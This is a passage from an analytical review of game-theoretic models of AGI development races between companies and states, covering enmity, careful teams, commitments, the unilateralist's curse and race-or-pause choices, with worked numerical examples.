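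In the earlier two-country example, the left side is 2 and the danger cost is 1. If the winner had to give the loser a little more than 2 out of its prize of 10, the left side would fall below 1, and both countries playing carefully would also become an equilibrium.

The gap between first and second place already gives these countries some enmity in the technical sense, even if they don't dislike each other. Hostility would lower B further. With the higher danger cost of 3, careful play by both countries remains an equilibrium unless second place is worth less than −2. For it to be worth that little, the loser would have to regard the rival's AGI as a serious harm.

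Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives, with each country switching permanently to the fast pace if the other does. Suppose that the danger cost is 1, that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and that the pace doesn't affect earnings before it arrives. Staying careful is worth 6 to each country. A country that speeds up first has a 10 per cent chance of getting 7 before its rival responds, and otherwise ends up in a fast race worth 5. That averages 5.2, so both countries do better by staying careful. If AGI instead has a 90 per cent chance of arriving in the next round, speeding up first is worth 6.8 and restraint fails. Friendly countries could therefore start racing just because AGI was close. Restraint also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up.

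Emery-Xu and colleagues name an existing rivalry and a large loss of security from coming second as sources of enmity. A team can also have high enmity because it wants the best for everyone and doubts that its rival does. Suppose a team thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival would use a safe AGI to impose a tyranny as bad as a disaster, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival would use it as well as the team itself would. Its enmity is 0.6, although it has no selfish interest in winning.

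In one hypothetical case, a team that holds back leaves its rival to win with a safety of 0.8. If the team races, each side has an even chance of winning, but the haste cuts safety to 0.6. Where e is the team's enmity towards its rival, holding back is worth 0.8(1 − e) to the team. Racing is worth 0.6 × ½ for its own victories plus 0.6 × ½ × (1 − e) for its rival's, or 0.6 − 0.3e. Racing is better for the team when e is above 0.4. At an enmity of 0.6, racing is worth 0.42 and holding back is worth 0.32, so the team races, and the chance of a safe AGI falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

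If the team is right about its rival, racing is defensible even from the viewpoint of someone who favors neither side. If it is wrong and the rival would have used AGI well, the team has given up a fifth of all possible outcomes and gained nothing. The rival may be reasoning in the same way. Two well-meaning teams that suspect each other, and each think they are protecting the world, would run the same dangerous race as two selfish teams.

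The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. He feared a German bomb in particular, and they presume that the United States would have accepted less risk if its rival had been Britain. But they also note, following Daniel Ellsberg, that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so a race that starts from distrust may continue for other reasons.

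A windfall clause would do little for a team with this kind of enmity. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided like money. A team that fears what its rival would do with an AGI wants a say in how the rival uses it, which a share of the profits doesn't provide.

### The dispute over who wins

How high enmity should be depends partly on what AGI would let its owner do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American case for high enmity towards China to three ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. That year Amodei proposed that a group of allied countries should advance quickly and limit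 their rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies.

The third idea, that the winner's lead would be permanent, matters most. If a dictator gained a two-year lead, others could still catch up, but they might never recover from a permanent one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the assumption of permanence, which its author says drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. People outside government also fear a permanent winner, and some have founded AI companies because they didn't trust the owner of another one.

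Others think the question of who wins is a distraction, because the winner would not be in control. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation, say that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race. They reply that "Artificial intelligence is winning", as quoted in Transformer.

A team that doubts AGI can be controlled may still choose to race. If the distrustful team's safety levels both fall to a tenth of their earlier values, holding back gives a safety of 0.08 and racing gives 0.06. The team still races once its enmity is above 0.4, because the threshold depends on the ratio between the two levels. Doubt about control makes the choice matter less but doesn't reverse it. To reverse it, the team would have to believe that racing destroys a larger share of the chance of a safe outcome. If racing halved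 that chance, the threshold would rise to 0.67.

The doubters have a stronger argument if it is possible for nobody to build AGI. With the original safety levels, the team with an enmity of 0.6 values racing at 0.42, so it would prefer a world without AGI only if it rated that world at more than 42 per cent of the way from disaster to its own victory. With safety at a tenth of those levels, the threshold is about 4 per cent, so almost anyone would rather that nobody built AGI, including people who are terrified of their rival. Much of the disagreement about who wins is therefore about how likely control is and whether stopping everyone is possible.

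Another objection is that the feared rival, China, may not be racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race between the US and China powerful but misleading. Transformer cites China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread applications through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop AGI. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

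The evidence about Chinese companies is more mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though with far less money than American companies have. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Published plans could also change. Still, the case for racing in the worked example assumed that the rival would win if the team held back. If the company most likely to win when an American company holds back is another American company, the relevant enmity is between those two companies, and fear of the Chinese government doesn't show how strong it is.

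### Talking a race into being

Enmity between teams, which this section has so far treated as fixed, may also grow with what people say about the race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the language of a race as a risk in itself, because it could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the language partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. They looked for other ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

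In the worked example, a team with an enmity of 0.3 holds back and a team with an enmity of 0.5 races. Speeches that raised a team's enmity from 0.3 to 0.5 would therefore start a race, even if the technology and the rival's behaviour stayed the same. The rival would hear the speeches too, and if they raised both teams' enmity from 0.5 to 1, the disaster risk in the first row of the earlier table would rise from zero to 50 per cent.

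Ó hÉigeartaigh has since put the point more strongly, according to a Transformer article based on a paper he co-wrote. He calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because acting on it could make it true. An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) also challenges the idea that AI is a contest with one winner. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, its contributors think the race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself come true.

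Some of those who warn that China could win the race have much to gain from saying so. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's later submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. A company can talk like this without feeling hostile to China, but its listeners may become hostile, and the Chinese government cannot easily tell whether such talk is lobbying or policy.

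The evidence that the talk has reduced safety is weaker. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the American plan came out, opening with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is only one person's account, but it describes the mechanism well. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the two countries has impeded an international safety framework, but it is difficult to separate the effects of competition from the effects of talking about it.

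*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people are using a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning established methods of risk analysis. Its history of those methods also suggests that enmity doesn't always lead to carelessness. American nuclear researchers devised the first of them at the height of the Cold War, and set limits on acceptable risk even while trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

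The race story is also compatible with different policies. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, used it to argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips. In spring 2026, after years of talk about a race, the US and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official discussions about AI.

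## One careful team among less careful ones

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team in a race the same enmity, so their results don't show what happens when one team is more careful than the rest. The benefit of having one such team depends on how the teams' separate precautions combine to determine the overall risk.

Economists have studied the same question for other shared goods. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguishes three rules for how contributions combine. Under the usual rule, everyone's contributions add up. Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as with a sea wall that lets water in at its lowest point. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest counts. Models of an AGI race use the adding-up and weakest-link rules, as well as one under which only the winner's precautions matter.

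### If the least careful team sets the risk

Polborn assumes a weakest-link rule. The teams develop versions of the same technology, which has a danger point that nobody knows in advance. Each team decides how loose to make its restrictions, and if any team goes past the danger point, all of them suffer a disaster. The danger point is the same for everyone, so if the loosest team is safe, the stricter ones are too.

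Looser restrictions also make a team more likely to win. A team gets π if it wins, 0 if it loses and −1 in a disaster. If F is the chance that the loosest team has passed the danger point, each team's expected payoff is:

(1 − F) × its chance of winning × π − F

Suppose one team is stricter than its rival. The rival's looseness already determines F, so the stricter team could loosen its restrictions to the same level and win more often without adding to the risk. It therefore does so, however small its π. In any equilibrium where each team settles on a definite level, all teams are equally loose, even if one fears disaster a thousand times more than its rival.

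Once the teams are level, further loosening does add to the risk. The team with the highest π has the most to gain from it, so a common level can last only if that team is content to stay there. The other teams' preferences have no effect. With N teams and a decisiveness of α, a level can last only if:

((N − 1)/N²) × α × π/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

Here π is the value for the most reckless team, and ε is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding disaster falls when a team loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent.

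For example, suppose there are two teams, decisiveness is 3, and the more reckless team values victory at 0.1 and the loss from disaster at 1. Loosening by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points, which adds 0.00075 to its expected payoff. Each 1 per cent fall in the chance of avoiding disaster lowers that payoff by 0.0105, because in a disaster the team suffers the loss of 1 and also misses out on the 0.05 it expected from winning. It therefore has no incentive to loosen if ε is at least 0.071.

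In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and the lowest risk that the teams can sustain then follows directly from the condition. Applied to different pairs of teams, his formula gives:

| How the two teams value victory | Disaster risk, decisiveness 3 | Disaster risk, decisiveness 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.1 | 6.7% | 42% |
| One at 0.1, the other at 0.01 | 6.7% | 42% |
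| Both at 0.01 | 0.7% | 6.9% |

Replacing one of two reckless teams with a much more careful one does not reduce the risk, but replacing both cuts it by a factor of six or more.

These figures are also the best case. In this example, any looser level of restrictions shared by all the teams is an equilibrium too, because no team gains by tightening its restrictions alone. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, and how decisive the contest must be for it to be the only one depends on the teams' values. Suppose that dropping every restriction leads to disaster half the time. Two teams that value victory at 0.1 then keep some restrictions only if decisiveness is at most 42. For two teams that value it at 0.01, the limit is 402.

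Polborn finds that a race is most dangerous with two teams, provided no team values victory more than it fears disaster. With five teams instead of two, the 6.7 per cent risk falls to 4.5 per cent, because slightly relaxing safety is less likely to decide a race with many rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite in a model where more firms mean less spending on safety. A large prize can change Polborn's result. If the most reckless team values victory at 3, three teams are more dangerous than two.

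The careful team gives in partly because loosening restrictions costs nothing. Polborn notes that if stronger technology also costs money, a team that cares much less about winning may stay stricter than the others. That team avoids the expense but still faces the danger created by the most aggressive team. Polborn compares this to gangs fighting over a city. Each gang gains from more violence, but too much of it provokes a government crackdown on all of them, including any relatively peaceful gang.

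Without a prize, the weakest-link rule encourages cooperation fairly well, because anyone who shirks lowers the total and suffers for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in a laboratory with players who moved in turn, and confirmed that the weakest-link rule led to the least shirking. Players in such games provide a shared good and have no contest to win, whereas Polborn's contest gives each team a private reason to be the weakest link.

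### Moving first, or stopping first

Polborn discusses AGI teams that move in turn only in a footnote, where he suggests that they would end up in the safest of the equilibria. In his numerical example, however, a first mover can make the race even safer if its choice is visible and final. If the careful team in the race with a 6.7 per cent risk commits to half the usual looseness, its rival can be less loose and still have a good chance of winning. The rival's best response lowers the risk to 4.9 per cent, and the careful team still wins 24 per cent of the races that end safely. Such a commitment doesn't work when the teams choose simultaneously, because the rival knows that the careful team would do better by being as loose as the rival.

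If the careful team withdraws completely, the rival can win with almost no risk. Even a team that values victory at 0.1 would rather withdraw than match an equally reckless rival if decisiveness is above 2.1, because an equal chance of winning no longer makes up for the danger. But it would much prefer the rival to withdraw. Withdrawing also leaves the AGI to the more reckless team, so it doesn't address worries about how that team would use it.

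Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a similar standoff between two firms that can stop at any time but can't start again. They assume that only advancing the most capable technology creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. At low risk, each firm keeps going regardless of what the other does. Past a certain level of risk, each would stop if its rival did. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race then ends once one stops, because the other no longer gains from continuing alone. If a stop takes a long time to detect, the first firm to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium, even though both firms would prefer to stop together.

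Slowing down is less drastic than stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves steadily, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. In one example, a leader that has just reached the limit of what is safe slows to the pace of safety progress while the follower catches up at full speed.

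What happens next depends on which of two equilibria the firms are in. In one, the follower also slows down when it draws level, and both stay safe permanently. In the other, the follower keeps racing, so the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. If the leader then resumes racing, it earns 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed down. Both equilibria exist at the same intermediate level of danger, so the leader can't tell from the danger which response to expect. At higher levels of danger, a short slowdown benefits the leader even if its rival never slows down.

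These firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A safety-first leader would therefore accept losing its lead in some cases where a profit-first leader would not. If the follower keeps racing, though, the leader's better motives add only the brief period of safety.

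### If only the winner's care counts

A careful team achieves much more in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the risk depends on the winning team's precautions. Their assumptions are enough to work out a case with two teams that differ in enmity. Suppose µ is 0.6, so that each team's capability lies between 0 and 0.6, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both have an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the disaster risk is 70 per cent.

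Now give one team an enmity of 0, so that only safety matters to it. If its safety level is higher than its rival's by d, it wins only when its capability is higher by more than d, which happens with a probability of:

(µ − d)²/(2µ²)

If the careful team raises its safety by a tiny amount, it gains that amount in every race it would still win. It also loses some close races, at a rate of (µ − d)/µ², to a rival that is less safe by d. The gain and the loss balance when:

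(µ − d)²/(2µ²) = d(µ − d)/µ², so d = µ/3

The gap is therefore 0.2, and the careful team wins 2/9 of the time.

The rival has an enmity of 1, so it gets nothing from a race it loses. Extra safety makes each of its victories more valuable but costs it some close races. These effects balance when its safety level equals its chance of winning divided by the rate at which extra safety loses races:

rival's safety = (7/9) ÷ (2/(3µ)) = 7µ/6 = 0.7

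The careful team's safety is 0.2 higher, at 0.9. Since it wins 2/9 of the time and the rival wins 7/9, the average safety of the winner is 0.744 and the disaster risk is 25.6 per cent. The same method gives the other rows of this table, in which the rival's enmity is always 1:

| First team | Its safety | Rival's safety | First team wins | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% | 70% |
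| Enmity of 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 40% | 57% |
| Enmity of 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 22% | 26% |
| Enmity of 0, and committed to complete safety | 1.00 | 0.77 | 19% | 18% |

The careful team loses more than three-quarters of its races, but the risk still falls by almost two-thirds, mainly because the rival more than doubles its own safety level. The rival has more reason to take precautions because they protect more victories: it wins 78 per cent of races against the careful team, compared with half against an equally reckless opponent. Extra precautions also lose it fewer races, because fewer races are close. Raising its safety level by 0.01 would lose it about 1.7 per cent of all races against a reckless opponent, but only 1.1 per cent against the careful team.

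If the rival kept its safety at 0.3, the careful team would choose 0.5, and the risk would fall only from 70 to 66 per cent. The same would happen if the rival wrongly believed that it faced another team with an enmity of 1. In this model, a team's good intentions reduce the risk by about 4 percentage points if its rival doesn't know about them and 44 if it does.

The rival's expected payoff also rises, from 0.15 to 0.54, because it wins more often and its victories are less likely to end in disaster. A win-first company might therefore be happy to have a safety-first competitor.

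A team with no enmity still doesn't choose complete safety, because the risk depends only on the winner and a careful team that never wins can't reduce it. At a safety level of 1, it would lose too many races to a team whose safety is 0.7. The less skill matters compared with carelessness, the more safety it has to give up. If µ is 0.3, the careful team chooses a safety of 0.45, and the risk is 63 per cent, compared with 85 per cent when both teams have an enmity of 1.

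The last row of the table shows that this compromise increases the risk. If the careful team could commit to complete safety before its rival chose, the rival would raise its own safety level to 0.77 and the risk would fall to 18 per cent. Without such a commitment, the careful team does best to lower its safety a little once it expects the rival to choose about 0.7. The rival foresees this, so it takes less care.

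The risk falls by 13 percentage points when one team's enmity drops from 1 to 0.5, and by another 31 when it drops from 0.5 to 0. A team that is only somewhat more responsible than its rival may therefore make little difference.

### If every team adds to the danger

If losing teams can also cause disasters, a careful team removes its own part of the danger, whether or not it wins and whatever its rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this could help.

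Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to spend on making its systems more capable. A lab that spends a higher share reaches the end of this period sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. With Gan's parameter values, a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Slower progress gives safety research more time before the most dangerous stages. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

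In the main example, three competing labs each spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster along the way. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three labs together, they would spend only 0.06 per cent, take 69 months and face a 6 per cent risk. They would still advance at that share because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months.

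If only one lab slows to this coordinated pace, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This drop is 27 per cent of the one the common rule achieves. Milder restraint by one lab achieves about the same share of what a matching rule for all three would. When one lab cuts its research to 10 per cent of compute, its rivals cut theirs to 46 per cent and the risk falls to 68 per cent, whereas holding all three labs to 10 per cent would bring it to 52 per cent.

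Most of this improvement comes directly from the careful lab. If its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, Gan's formula would put the risk at 61 per cent, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, nearly all the benefit came from the rival's response. A lab that adds up the dangers as Gan does has good reason to be careful even if nobody notices, but it can't expect to remove much more than its own third of the hazard.

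The rivals' response can also go the wrong way. When one lab slows down, each of the others has a better chance at the prize, which pulls it in two directions. It has more to lose from a disaster, so it has a reason to slow down. It is also in a closer contest with fewer serious rivals, where a head start counts for more, so it has a reason to speed up. Gan shows that if one of N similar labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too when:

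prize ÷ value of a lab's other business > N(N − 2)

If the ratio is below this limit, the rivals speed up. With two labs, the limit is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, it is 3, the same as the ratio in Gan's main example, so a very small slowdown there doesn't change the rivals' speed. With five, it is 15. So a careful lab is more likely to make its rivals speed up in a crowded industry than when it has a single competitor, especially if the labs already have valuable businesses that don't depend on winning.

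Racing and the common rule lead to very different results because a lab weighs delay very differently from the industry as a whole. Under the common rule, the labs would accept another month's delay if it raised their chance of avoiding disaster by 0.25 per cent of its current value. A racing lab would require an increase of 8.3 per cent. About 0.5 percentage points of the difference arise because the lab counts only its own third of the losses that its speed may cause. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

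Gan removes these two motives separately, which gives some idea of what a change of heart at all three labs might achieve. If the labs still wanted the prize but treated everyone's losses from their research as their own, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. If they counted only their own losses but speed no longer helped them win, it would fall to 12 per cent. In this example, losing interest in winning reduces the risk more than caring about others does. But when Gan sets the risk of the original race at 25 per cent, the order reverses, and the labs race faster without the contest than they do when they count everyone's losses.

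Spending more on safety doesn't fully substitute for going slower. If all the labs raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their compute, they respond to the lower danger by raising capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Gan concludes that safety audits, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, may reduce the risk but won't slow the race. A careful team would have to limit its speed as well as improve its precautions.

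All of these percentages are illustrative. The figures of 18 months and 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend 50 per cent, but no strength produces that share if the original race takes less than about 13 months. The labs choose a constant share at the start and cannot react to what their rivals do later. The comparison between one lab and a common rule is probably more reliable than any single risk figure, because one lab acting alone leaves two of the three sources of danger in place under a wide range of assumed values.

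### Committing to caution

Several of these results depend on whether a careful team can make its rivals believe that it will stay careful. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower progress, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. A commitment here is a promise that the company can't break, or can't break without serious harm to itself.

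The calculation with unequal enmity gives a reason to distrust anything less. Suppose a team with an enmity of 1 persuades its rival that it has no enmity and will choose a safety of 0.9. The rival chooses 0.7. The deceiver's best response is then about 0.56, which wins it 71 per cent of the races and raises its expected payoff from 0.15 to 0.40. A reckless team would therefore gladly make the same announcement as a careful one. (The risk does fall to about 40 per cent while the deception lasts, since both teams are more careful than they would be in an openly hostile race.)

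Sincere promises can fail too. Gan finds that if the labs all pledged to keep to the coordinated pace, each would gain by speeding up again, so the pledge would not hold without enforcement. A lab might sign in good faith and find a year later that it can't justify the cost to its investors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues rightly claim only that commitments help in some environments. Under Gan's condition on the size of the prize, rivals would respond to restraint by speeding up. In Polborn's model, a commitment makes the rival more careful, but the committing team gives up much of its chance of winning. A profit-first team would accept that loss only if the race had become dangerous enough. A safety-first team would accept it more readily, so it is more likely to make a commitment it wants to keep.

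A government could also enter the race with its own project, designed for safety rather than speed. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could offer a safer way to develop AGI and encourage private firms to take more care, and that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues again say this holds only in some environments. In their model, adding competitors generally shifts the industry's resources towards speed, so a public project has to be careful enough to outweigh that effect.

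A public project can also be too slow to matter. In Gan's example, a fourth lab that took 69 months while three others took 18 would win the prize less than 1 per cent of the time, so the private labs would have almost no reason to change their behaviour because of it. A public project would have more influence if it were a serious contender, but to become one it would have to take on some of the risks it was meant to avoid.

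The models compare as follows:

| Model | Whose care determines the risk | Effect of one careful team | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polborn | The least careful team's | None if the teams choose simultaneously. In one example, committing first cuts the risk from 6.7% to 4.9% | Every team has some stake in winning |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The more advanced firm's | Either lasting safety or a lost lead | Depends on whether the follower slows down after catching up |
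| Armstrong and colleagues, with unequal enmity | The winner's | Risk falls from 70% to 26% | The rival knows that the team is careful; µ is 0.6 |
| Gan | Every lab's, added together | Risk falls from 75% to 57% | Three labs with illustrative values; rivals may speed up if the prize is small |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Depends on how firms divide resources between speed and safety | Rivals slow down too | The commitment is credible; helps in some environments |

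## Teams with the same aim but different beliefs about the danger

A safety-first team holds back only when it thinks a system is dangerous. Suppose two such teams will not launch a system if they put the chance of disaster above 1 per cent. One estimates the chance at 0.1 per cent and launches, just as a win-first team would, while the other estimates it at 5 per cent and holds back. An outsider would probably mistake the team that launched for a win-first one.

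A bad test result may not separate the confident team from the win-first team, which would ignore it. Suppose the result is ten times likelier if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. The confident team's estimate of the danger should then rise from 0.1 to 0.99 per cent, which is still just under its limit, so it launches anyway. A result eleven times likelier would raise the estimate to 1.09 per cent and stop the launch. A team can therefore mean well, take its tests seriously and still carry on after a warning that alarms others. Unsafe conduct can also arise without a liking for risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) traces it to the momentum of players' early choices, their responses to the opponent and their fear of falling behind.

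### The most optimistic team decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that honest disagreement makes a group too likely to act. In their model, any one of N agents can take a step alone, and each wants to take it only if it would do good overall. Each agent's estimate of the value is the true value plus a random error. If the step is in fact harmful, and each agent has a chance p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is:

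1 − (1 − p)^N

If five teams each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a launch safe, all five judge correctly 59 per cent of the time, so at least one launches 41 per cent of the time. With ten teams, at least one launches 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

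None of these teams is selfish or biased towards launching. Their average estimate may be very good, but the team with the highest estimate decides, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth when there are more teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. Here, even without a prize, a careful team that has made a mistake can set the risk for everyone, as one reckless team could in Polborn's model.

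The 41 per cent figure is correct only if the teams make their mistakes independently. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. If the errors were identical, the chance of a wrong launch would be 10 per cent. With partial overlap, it would be between 10 and 41 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful explosion. He vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His aim seems to have stayed the same while his beliefs about that threat changed twice. Bostrom and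 colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to reveal what he knew.

### Ways to lift the curse

The obvious remedy is for the teams to share their evidence before anyone acts, but Bostrom and colleagues see several difficulties. The evidence may itself be dangerous to spread, the teams may not know who the others are, and people with the same facts often still disagree. Competing companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

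A team that cannot consult the others should decide as if none of them will launch, because its choice makes no difference if another team launches anyway. Suppose that there are five teams, that half of all such systems are safe, that each team judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that the other four act on their own judgement. If none of those four launches, all of them must have judged the system unsafe. A fifth team that judged it safe should then put the chance that it is safe at about 1 in 730, and hold back.

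*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this reasoning to object that the curse applies only to teams that haven't thought it through, because simply acting on one's own judgement is not an equilibrium among rational, well-meaning teams. But every team holding back need not be an equilibrium either. If the others would hold back whatever they believed, a team learns nothing from their not launching and may as well trust its own judgement. In the equilibrium between these extremes, a team that judges the system safe launches only some of the time. By the essay's method, it launches half the time if there are five teams and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. That lowers the chance of a wrong launch from 41 to 23 per cent, which is still high.

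Bostrom and colleagues also propose that teams keep their own opinions but give up the right to act on them alone, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". They could leave the decision to one team, to an existing institution or to a vote. For the same five teams, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Who decides to launch | A dangerous system goes ahead | A safe system is held back |
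|---|---|---|
| Any team, on its own judgement | 41% | under 0.01% |
| Any team, allowing for the others' silence | 23% | 5% |
| One team chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| At least four of the five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | under 0.01% | 41% |

Under the rule in the bottom row, the most pessimistic team decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. For AGI, requiring four votes out of five looks better than requiring a bare majority, because a three-to-two vote still leaves a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. That is far too high if the danger is a catastrophe.

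Voting works this well only because the teams' errors are independent. If all five teams share a mistaken theory of what makes an AI dangerous, they will vote for the same mistake. Overlapping errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting less effective against it.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired them. A vote among only those who have the means would leave these people out. This is a problem for AGI because people who think it is too dangerous to build are unlikely to run companies that build it. National laws don't settle the matter either, because the most optimistic country can still permit what the others forbid.

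Scientists have agreed to pause research over safety concerns before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. But a team that paused in an AGI race would risk more than the several months of research the microbiologists gave up, because it could lose the whole prize.

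### When going it alone turns out well

Hornbein (2020) objects in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that history is full of people who were right to act without permission. He points out that Bostrom and colleagues admitted in a 2013 draft of their paper that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The published version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War that most colleagues with access would presumably have kept secret.

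Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the rest. They add that past societies were often too deferential, which the curse may have helped correct, while modern science rewards people for being original and first. Famous cases alone make it hard to tell which side is right. But the objection is weaker when a mistake cannot be undone. Galileo's case was not like that, because others could have ignored him if he had been wrong.

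In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks institutions already deal with the problem in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI is all three. On this view, an AGI team should be more willing to trust its own judgement if someone else will test the system before it can do harm.

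The curse is worst among teams that overrate their own judgement. In the example, a team that knew it was wrong one time in ten would not launch on its own verdict if a disaster were more than nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, even if it were the only team.

### Selfish teams that would rather stop

A disaster would hurt selfish teams too, so fear of one might slow a race between them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two self-interested states that can each race or pause on the way to superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant work. A state that races gets there sooner, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. They base this figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that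 scale.

Each state values a safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either loses control, both suffer a cost of C, which can be greater than 1. Suppose the rival has a chance q of winning when both make the same choice. Racing has a safety of s, here 0.85, and B measures the head start it gives. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when:

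C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If the rival races, pausing is better only when:

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

A state that is behind faces a larger q, so it needs a greater fear of disaster before it will stop. With a W of 1 and a B of 1.5, as in one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, the formulas give these ranges for C:

| Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
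|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

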